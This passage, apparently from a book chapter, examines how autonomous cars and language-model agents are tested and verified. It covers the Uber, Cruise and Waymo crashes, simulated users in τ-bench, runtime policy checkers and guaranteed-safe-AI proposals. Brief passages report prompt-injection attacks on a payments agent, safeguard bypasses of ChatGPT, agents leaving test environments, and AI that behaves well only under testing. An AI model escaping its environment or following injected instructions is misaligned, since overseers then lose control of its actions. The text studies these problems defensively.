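| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
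| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a goal assigned according to its type. It normally assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. It assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

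The unstable classification was a perception fault. A design fault made it much worse, because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its classification changed. It therefore repeatedly treated someone walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. The missing goal reflected an obviously false assumption about people. Pedestrians in the drone video from Aachen crossed this way hundreds of times an hour, so such crossings easily count as "reasonably foreseeable" under IEEE 2846.

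The system limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, and assuming no delay in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It still had that much room a little over two seconds before impact, so a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been early enough for the car to stop.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about the car braking hard for hazards that didn't exist. The operator was supposed to intervene, but the system didn't alert her until the second was over. By then the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the system began only a gradual slowdown. Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash, because the system let braking build up only slowly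 and the car would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph.

The design therefore also assumed that the operator would be watching. The NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blames Uber for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving.

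Uber then changed most of this. The software now keeps an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brakes without the delay. Uber also restored the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking, and resumed testing at no more than 25 mph. In a simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman, which shows that Uber had fixed the faults it knew about.

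### San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian thrown by another car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco stepped onto a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at nearly 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She was severely hurt, and the Nissan's driver fled.

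Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan and checked whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, but not whether they might hit each other. Its model of the environment did not allow for other road users changing one another's paths.

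Exponent concluded that the car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, disputes that the impact was unavoidable. Exponent itself calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The woman landed in its lane at that moment, so the car would have had to respond instantly.

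The earlier collision gave the car much more time to react. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in full view of the Cruise car's camera. Even if the Cruise car had taken a second to respond, gentle braking of about 2 m/s² would have stopped it before the point where it hit her. Instead it sped up slightly. Exponent's comparison with a human driver assumes a reaction time of two to three seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, so it is weak evidence of what a computer could have done.

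A driverless car could brake whenever two other road users nearby have collided, which happens so rarely that the rule would barely delay it. If it braked whenever two of them might collide, it would hardly move in a city, because 20 nearby road users make 190 pairs. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking the woman through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Any particular sequence of this kind is very unlikely, but Koopman argues that a driverless car must respond reasonably to the vast majority of bad events that other people cause.

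The dragging had different causes. The car's own body partly hid the woman from its laser sensors, and the software classified the impact as a side collision. After a side collision, the car was designed to pull over out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept this as a place to stop. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them, and the car stopped only after it registered that a wheel was slipping.

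Pulling over after a minor collision with another car is sensible if nobody is under the driverless car. The design made this manoeuvre depend on how the software interpreted a collision it had just failed to predict, and left the company's remote staff no time to look at the video first.

California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation after Cruise had gone out of business. Its *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) reports Cruise's statement that the updated car would have remained stationary after the impact. The recall concerned behaviour after a collision, so it did not address the software's failure to predict that one road user might hit another.

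### Atlanta and Austin, 2025 and 2026: stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must wait. The NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025) describes a driverless car in Atlanta that stopped for such a bus on 22 September 2025, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm while students were getting off. The car belonged to Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

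Waymo's recall notice, the NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why some of its cars stopped waiting for school buses and drove on. The cars are designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This was harmless until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 resulting traffic citations and no collisions.

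The cars had detected the buses and initially slowed or stopped, but they incorrectly modelled what the bus drivers wanted. A city bus driver trying to pull out wants nearby cars to move, whereas a school bus driver with lights flashing needs them to stay where they are. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. According to the notice, the cars now prioritise staying put for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. This is a better remedy than improving the prediction alone, because the car should wait even when the prediction is wrong.

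The violations continued, and at least one appears to have had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

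As in Tempe, the system relied on someone working for the company. An engineer could model the assistant as someone who sometimes gives the wrong answer, and require a second opinion before the car passes anything that might be a school bus. The extra wait would be well worth it to avoid a mistake that could kill a child.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it has received no school-bus citations since March. If so, later changes may have solved the problem, although violations can go uncited.

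Other assumptions have failed since. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that closed a ramp. At the end of November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped when police signalled by hand. The police signals posed the same difficulty as the school buses, because the car had to stop and then judge correctly when the reason for stopping had ended.

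### How many miles would be enough

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that letting driverless cars drive and counting the crashes, an alternative to listing everything people might do, can't produce the evidence society will want. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and assumed that people would accept driverless cars only if the cars were a thousand times safer, with one death per 10⁹ hours. At an average of 30 mph, 10⁹ hours is 30 billion miles.

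Even 30 billion miles without a death would not reliably distinguish a system that fails too often from one that never fails. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and testers run 1/p independent trials. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^(1/p). The researchers use the inequality 1 − x ≥ e^(−2x) to prove that this is at least e⁻², or 13.5%, for any p below 0.1. So a test of this length has at least a 13% chance of passing a system that fails too often.

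The bound makes the test look better than it is, because for small p the true chance is close to e⁻¹, or 37%. To reduce it to 5%, testers need about three times as many trials, or 90 billion miles without a death.

Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. At that pace, 30 billion miles would take nearly 290 years.

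The researchers add that the count must start again after even a one-line change to the planning software, because the change may have introduced a new failure. This is too strict as a general rule, since a small change leaves much of the earlier evidence relevant. But the school-bus fault shows how difficult it is to work out how much. The feature that gave way to priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until engineers changed a different part of the software. Waymo released that version a month after passing 100 million miles, so those miles could not have revealed the problem.

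The argument is much weaker against more modest claims. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) gives the average for human drivers in Germany as about one accident per 100,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a car does better would take 300,000 accident-free hours, or nine million miles at 30 mph. Waymo's fleet covered that distance in less than five weeks. Even for deaths, 90 million miles without one would show that a car beats the human rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed. Driving by a large fleet can therefore show that its cars are safer than the average driver, though not that they are a thousand times safer. But Popov and colleagues point out that a manufacturer can do only limited test driving before it puts large numbers of cars on the road.

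### What a good average leaves out

The October 2023 crash was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, according to the report Cruise released. Five million miles without such an injury are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 1.7 million miles, so the crash was compatible with the earlier record.

Comparisons between Cruise cars and human drivers could also change a great deal depending on whose injury count they use. NHTSA lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries, while Cruise counted one injury. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of driving.

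Waymo's school-bus violations have the same problem. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving some two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. With so few events, the 95% interval runs from one per 0.7 million miles to one per 2.3 million. But *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 documented incidents in Austin alone by 24 November. A rate per encounter with a stopped school bus would also be more informative than a rate per mile, because most of the miles were driven nowhere near one.

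A comparison with human drivers can also set a low standard, because a car can do better than they do and still pass a school bus while children are crossing. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's belief that its November fix made its cars better than people at handling these situations. That may well be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in the Austin incident.

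A rare failure can have little effect on an average, as an invented example shows. Suppose that human drivers injure someone once every million miles, and a driverless fleet injures someone in an ordinary crash once every five million. The fleet also has an undiscovered fault that injures someone once every 50 million miles. Over 100 million miles, human drivers would injure about 100 people, while the fleet would injure about 20 in ordinary crashes and two more because of the fault. The fleet would therefore cause 78% fewer injuries than human drivers instead of 80%. That difference would be too small to detect statistically, since chance alone would often move the fleet's total by four or five.

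The fleet would be much safer than human drivers, but an engineer could still prevent two of the injuries by finding the fault. The average helps a city decide whether to allow the cars, but it doesn't show the engineer what the software fails to allow for.

Some kinds of event may never have occurred. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a particular kind of crash, the true rate could still be as high as one in 33 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have such a crash about every four months. A fleet five times as large would have one every three or four weeks, even with the same software.

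Averages also assume that failures are more or less independent. A person who misunderstands school-bus signals affects one car, but a software release can put the same error in 3,000 cars at once. Surroundings can also cause many cars to fail together. During a mass power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked streets and the company had to suspend its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. One stationary car is a nuisance, but dozens at once can block ambulances, and millions of miles in normal conditions would not reveal this risk. Shared software also makes errors quicker to correct. Waymo could update every affected car in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

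### The limits of simulated traffic

Engineers can cheaply simulate billions of miles of driving and fill them with dangerous situations, but the simulated people have to behave like real ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking whether they do is as hard as checking the car itself.

Suppose engineers have tested a simulator against real driving, and it predicts the accident rate of their present software almost perfectly. They then install new software that, once in 100 million hours, makes a strange move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. (The researchers give only the probability, 10⁻⁸, but reading it as a rate per hour fits their target.) The old software never made that move, so the engineers have no data on how people respond to it, and the simulated drivers may carry on as normal. If so, the simulator would still be accurate for the old software but would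 miss a failure ten times more frequent than the target allows.

This matters a great deal when people negotiate, as when two drivers reach a narrow gap together and each waits to see what the other does. It matters less when the other person's behaviour doesn't depend on the car. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash used the woman's known positions, and she would probably have kept walking even if the car had braked earlier.

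Testing a fixed list of scenarios avoids some of this difficulty, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that engineers may tune the car to pass the list. They are also sceptical of counting how often a human test driver has to intervene. Interventions are much more common than crashes, so they provide more data, but the situations that lead to the rarest crashes may be quite different from those that lead to ordinary near misses. The count will also be lower if the car is tested on empty roads.

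Popov and colleagues try to get more out of limited data by calculating the accident rate from events that happen more often than accidents. In their model, a car moves at random between eight situations, defined by whether it is at a junction, whether it is going fast and whether a hazard requires it to brake. An accident can happen only if a hazard arises and the car fails to deal with it, for example because its sensors miss it or detect it late. Engineers can estimate how often hazards arise from recordings of human driving, and how often the sensors miss them from separate tests.

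The calculation's accuracy depends on its list of situations and the data for each. The change from crossing a junction at speed to braking there occurred only twice in the recordings, so the model's estimate of its frequency could be wrong by a large factor. The basic model also includes only hazards that require braking, so it would place a car that had stopped for a school bus and then drove past the children in a situation where no accident can happen.

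## Language-model agents: users, websites and tools that do not behave as modelled

Simulated people matter even more in testing language-model agents than in testing cars. These agents use a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, to call software tools and carry out tasks such as rebooking a flight, repairing a program or filling in a web form. Hiring people to talk to an agent after every change would be slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second language model play the user.

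A language-model agent's environment consists of its users, its tools and everything the tools can reach. Users change their minds, or leave out a fact because they don't know it matters. A payment service may take the money and then time out, leaving the agent unsure whether to try again. A website's layout may change, or the last seat may sell after the agent reads the page but before it books. A page may also contain instructions that an attacker planted to redirect the agent (prompt injection). The agent may also deal with another agent, perhaps one that runs on the same model and makes the same mistakes.

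Some variation comes from the agent's own randomness, which belongs to the system S rather than the environment E. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always takes the most likely word. An engineer can measure this randomness by giving the agent the same conversation many times. To measure the effect of the environment, the engineer keeps the agent fixed and changes the user.

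*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used four language models to simulate a shop's customer. The agent ran on GPT-4o throughout, but its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. The agent's replies also affect the simulated user. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8% of its workflows when the agent reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the agent also repeated what the user had just tried. The simulated user had been losing track of its attempts, and the fuller replies gave it a record of them.

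### A shop with one right answer

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks set in an imaginary shop and 50 in an imaginary airline. The agent has tools for looking up and changing records, and a written policy to follow. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see.

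In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent should tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64, and process only the return.

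When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct result and checks that the agent's messages contain both figures. The conversation can take any route to that result. The check is fast and needs no human judge, but it works only because Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction to leave exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction left out the payment method, for instance, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time.

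This excludes much of what makes customers difficult. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated customer cannot decline the goal in its instruction and ends the conversation only when it has achieved it. E therefore contains no customer who gives up halfway or decides to keep the water bottle. The tools are also deterministic, so the same call on the same database always has the same result and never times out.

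The check can also miss a breach of policy. If an agent processes the return without first asking Mei Davis to confirm, it breaks the shop's rules but leaves the database in the correct state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that passing may be necessary for success but is not sufficient.

### Eight successes in a row

An airline's agent handles the same request from thousands of customers, so succeeding once is not enough. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this chance is p^k, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed eight times in a row only about 43% of the time.

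To estimate pass^k, testers run a task n times, count the successes, c, and calculate C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The result is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With three successes in four runs, three of the six pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%.

In 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks at a single attempt. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. If every task had had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%. The actual figure was much higher because the agent completed some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

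Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore differ greatly in reliability. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The second is easier to deploy because engineers can find the kind of request that fails and send it to a human.

Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero and the simulated customer's to one, so most of the variation between attempts presumably came from the customer's wording. The low pass^8 therefore mainly shows that the agent was sensitive to how customers phrased the same request.

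### Harder customers and messier surroundings

The 2024 scores are out of date. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely complete more than 80% of the tasks in the older tests. But *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton's agent leaderboard, lists faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, so an agent could fail such a task by acting correctly. Sierra has since corrected many tasks and released successor tests with more demanding environments.

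| Test | What it adds to the environment | Tasks completed at one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop (2024) | A simulated customer and a written policy | 61.2% (GPT-4o in 2024) |
| τ²-bench, telecom (2025) | A customer who must operate a phone | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| τ-Voice (2026) | Noise, accents and interruptions | 26–38% (three voice systems at launch) |
| τ³-Banking (2026) | 698 internal documents to search | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

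The telecom score comes from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. In this test the agent must talk a simulated customer through repairs, such as switching off airplane mode, and the customer has 30 tools for checking and changing the phone. *τ²-Bench* (2025) notes that these tools make the customer's behaviour more predictable. They limit how the customer can act on the phone, much as a fixed set of signals limits how a disk can affect its driver. A real customer might press the wrong button, or claim to have switched off airplane mode when they haven't.

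Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes a voice test whose simulated callers may have an accent, ring from a noisy café on a poor connection, and interrupt when they have heard enough. Agents that reason in text complete about 85% of tasks of the same kind. Voice agents often fail at the first step, because they mishear a letter in a name or email address and can't identify the caller. *τ-Voice* attributes 79–90% of the failures to the agent rather than to the simulated caller or the test.

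Each task in the banking test requires information from 18.6 documents on average. When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 9.3% on all four of four attempts (pass^4). GPT-5.5 later raised these figures to 37.4% and 20.6%, a proportionally larger gain in reliability than in average success. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists a leading score of 51.3% at the start of December 2026.

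Agents have particular trouble with ambiguous requests in another test, CAR-bench. Its best baseline agent, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded three times in a row on 80% of ordinary tasks but on only 46% of those where it had to resolve an ambiguity.

### Real people in place of simulated ones

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether simulated customers are a good guide to real ones. They chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, with difficulty measured by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom played the customer in four tasks.

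The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with a simulated average of 50%, which resulted from how the researchers had chosen the tasks. The gap was much larger for tasks at particular simulated success rates. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

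Chance probably explains part of the first difference, since a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the second. The average shop task succeeded about 68% of the time with this simulated customer, so luck in choosing tasks at the 60% level would, if anything, have improved the later results. However, each level had only three tasks, which is very few.

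The agent also served some people much worse than others. It succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A test with a single simulated customer cannot show such differences, just as the handover robot's average success rate did not show that one volunteer succeeded only six times in ten.

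*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 451 American participants, all 165 original tasks and 31 simulated customers. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

Simulated customers were too helpful. When asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while a simulated customer in the same task answered in polite full sentences and said it didn't remember its order number. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of those from people, compared with 1% of those from customers simulated by GPT-4o. When the agent brought up the wrong booking, a participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while the simulated customer apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

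Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator behave more like a person by instructing it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Some of its habits became more human, but it overdid others, and its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another.

The participants were also only playing customers. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. Some participants presumably misread the instructions for their role, an error real customers can't make. So 63.6% isn't the success rate with real customers either, though it is better evidence than a figure from simulators alone.

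People's judgments of success also differed from the results of the database check. Participants in the larger study considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Faulty tasks may account for some of this difference. Either way, the test's requirement Φ is as open to question as its model of the customer.

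### Sounding human is not enough

Some simulated users are convincing. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents, four annotators saw pairs of sessions and had to pick the one with the real user. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments, so they did little better than guessing.

A simulated user can sound real and still lead to the wrong test result. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulators with 483 human conversations about shop and airline tasks. The simulators that best matched human style did not necessarily reproduce how often, or how, the agent failed with people.

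In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing methods for judging user simulators would detect a faulty one. They planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early or approving broken work. Four earlier methods detected at most six of the ten, and some of their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work. None detected favouritism towards one agent, although this fault changed the agents' ranking.

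The team's own method detected all ten faults, but the team designed it after seeing which faults the other methods had missed, which weakens this evidence. When the team applied the method to six simulators, using 351 real sessions, no simulator came first on all of the method's three measures.

### Checking every action before it happens

An engineer who can't model users accurately can try to prove a property that holds whatever users do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that some verification systems also treat the language model itself as nondeterministic. The proof then covers any output the model might produce. Safety has to come from something other than the model, usually a program that checks each tool call and can block it.

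Such a check is necessary because the tools often lack one. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in τ-bench and τ²-bench will carry out any properly formatted call, even one the policy forbids. If a customer talks the agent into cancelling a non-refundable booking, the tool cancels it.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules for a checking program. The program relies only on what users have said and what tools have returned, never on the agent's claims. With a fairly small open model as the agent, 66.3% of the calls that changed airline records broke the policy without the checks, compared with 2.6% with them. The agent also made fewer calls that changed records, 116 instead of 353, but it completed tasks more consistently.

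The translation from policy to rules is error-prone. The language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that look users up to authenticate them, so no conversation could have got past that point. Automatic checks for such defects rejected or repaired 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the shop rules.

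Yu and colleagues also tested an agent that handles bank payments, with attackers' instructions planted in the data it reads. Without protection, the attackers achieved their goal 46.5% of the time. A rule allowing payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the payment history helped reduce this to zero. But the rule also caused a false alarm by blocking a legitimate payment whose account number appeared only in the bill the user wanted to pay. Without attacks, the checks lowered the share of completed tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%.

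### What one system proves and what it assumes

A checker that only blocks calls may leave the agent stuck halfway through a task. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore also verifies a plan before the agent acts. The language model writes the plan in a small programming language, specifying which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks the plan against formal rules. A language model helped draft these rules from the policy, and the researchers checked them by hand.

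Suppose an airline allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking, provided they haven't yet flown any part of the trip. A plan might look up the reservation, work out how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if it was no more than 24 hours ago. Dafny rejects this plan because it never checks whether the customer has flown. The rule it breaks can be written as

for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and returned "no flights flown".

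The language model then repairs the plan and submits it again. When a plan passes completely, Dafny has proved three things about every possible path through it:

- Every tool call satisfies the tool's precondition, such as a payment being greater than zero.
- The plan always has a permitted next step until it ends.
- The sequence of calls obeys every formal rule.

The agent may still stray from its plan, and Dafny cannot always verify a plan completely. A run-time monitor therefore checks each call against the same rules and blocks any call that would break one. The agent can then look in the plan for another way to continue.

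These guarantees assume almost nothing about users. The rules concern only tool calls, their inputs and their results, so an angry or dishonest customer can't get the agent to cancel a reservation without the required checks. For the same reason, the proof doesn't establish that customers get what they want. If a customer has two reservations that qualify for cancellation and the agent cancels the wrong one, it has broken neither of the airline's rules. If the airline made an exception for illness, a rule could require the agent to record that reason but couldn't establish that the customer was ill.

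The assumptions about tools are much stronger. The proof about the plan assumes that each tool's result satisfies a stated postcondition, such as a payment tool returning a confirmation number. The monitor also checks each result and stops the task if the postcondition fails, but by then the tool has already acted. A result can also satisfy its postcondition and still be false. If the airline's database hasn't yet recorded this morning's flight, the tool will return "no flights flown" in the correct format.

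Even a true result can go out of date. The rule requires an earlier check but doesn't limit how much earlier. If the customer spends half an hour looking for a credit card and the flight leaves in the meantime, the cancellation still satisfies the rule. This can't happen in a test where only the agent changes the database, but an airline's records change all the time.

The monitor must also cover everything the agent does. In 2026, AI developers reported that agents had left their test environments and reached other systems, so the assumed boundaries of those environments were wrong.

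On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, agents using Soteria broke no rules, while the best alternative reached 93% compliance. The perfect score was inevitable, because the monitor blocks any call that would break the rules used for scoring. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, at 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark. A verified fallback plan seems to prevent much of the loss in task completion that blocking alone can cause.

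In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification of each policy rule. It then writes a checking program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof does not show that the specification states the policy correctly.

### Probabilities learned from past runs

Some dangers are hard to express as a rule about a single call, because an agent may take a series of steps that are each permitted but often end badly. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates this risk with a Markov chain built from records of earlier runs, as the study of distracted drivers did with steering data. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that the run will stay safe from its present state, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold set by the user.

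The method comes with a statistical bound on how far the learned probabilities may be from the true ones, but such bounds can require a lot of data. By a standard formula, about 18,000 independent observations are enough to estimate one probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and a chain contains many probabilities. States that agents rarely enter, which may include the most dangerous ones, will have the fewest observations.

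The bound also assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones. Suppose a monitor is trained on conversations with simulated customers who are patient and supply every detail. Its estimates of how often the agent recovers from a mistake could be very accurate for those customers but too optimistic for people who answer in three words.

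## Proposals to prove advanced AI safe with a model of the world

The rule checkers for language-model agents each cover one narrow job, such as changing airline bookings. Some researchers want similar proofs for much more powerful AI systems, including any that might behave well only while people are testing them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general proposal. One of its 17 authors, Seshia, also co-wrote the paper that describes verification in terms of a system S, an environment E and a requirement Φ.

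They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence that a system is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Good test results can also go out of date, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars after getting used to them.

The proposal has three parts. A world model, a more ambitious version of E, describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification, like Φ, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works, because the verifier can check each plan before anything acts on it. Supporters call this a gatekeeper.

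### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. They give six levels for the world model.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of cause-and-effect models, tested against models made by people |
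| 3 | Cause-and-effect models with probabilities, fully checked by human experts |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the basic laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 resembles the search robot's first proofs, which held for every possible sequence of sensor reports. Engineers can prove few requirements about outcomes at this level, because outcomes depend on what the world does. They can also mix levels within one system, so they might verify its sensors at Level 5 and use a much weaker model for the people around it.

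Specifications range from none to one that covers everything people might want in any situation. The rules for the factory cart and the robot arm are at Level 3 of 7, hand-written requirements for limited properties. Verifiers range from those that give no guarantee to those that produce a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three of the 11 verifier levels strong enough. But even a perfect proof about a Level 1 simulator would be no more reliable than the simulator itself.

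### Sets of probability distributions

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be an AI system with human-level abilities. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which allows for a set of possible behaviours for each person, much as the robot arm's proof allows for any hand movement below the speed limit.

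They treat ignorance about probabilities similarly. For each situation and action, the world model can return a set of probability distributions over what happens next, and the guarantee must hold for the worst one.

Suppose an AI system controls a battery for a town of 10,000 homes. The rest of the town's electricity arrives through a line that can carry four megawatts. The town draws three megawatts on a normal evening and 4.5 on a high-demand evening. The battery can supply one megawatt, so a charged battery can keep the line within its limit on a high-demand evening. The AI system could instead sell the stored energy in the afternoon. The specification allows at most a 5% chance of overloading the line on any evening.

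A new tariff has changed people's habits, and engineers know only that the chance of high demand is between 2% and 8%, so the set contains every distribution over high and normal demand within that range. If the AI system sells the energy, the line overloads whenever demand is high. The chance of an overload is 8% under the worst distribution, so the verifier rejects the plan. With a single estimate of 5%, the midpoint, the verifier would have approved it. If the AI system keeps the battery charged, the line overloads only when demand is high and the battery fails to respond. The battery fails one time in ten, so the worst chance of an overload is 0.8%, and the verifier approves the plan.

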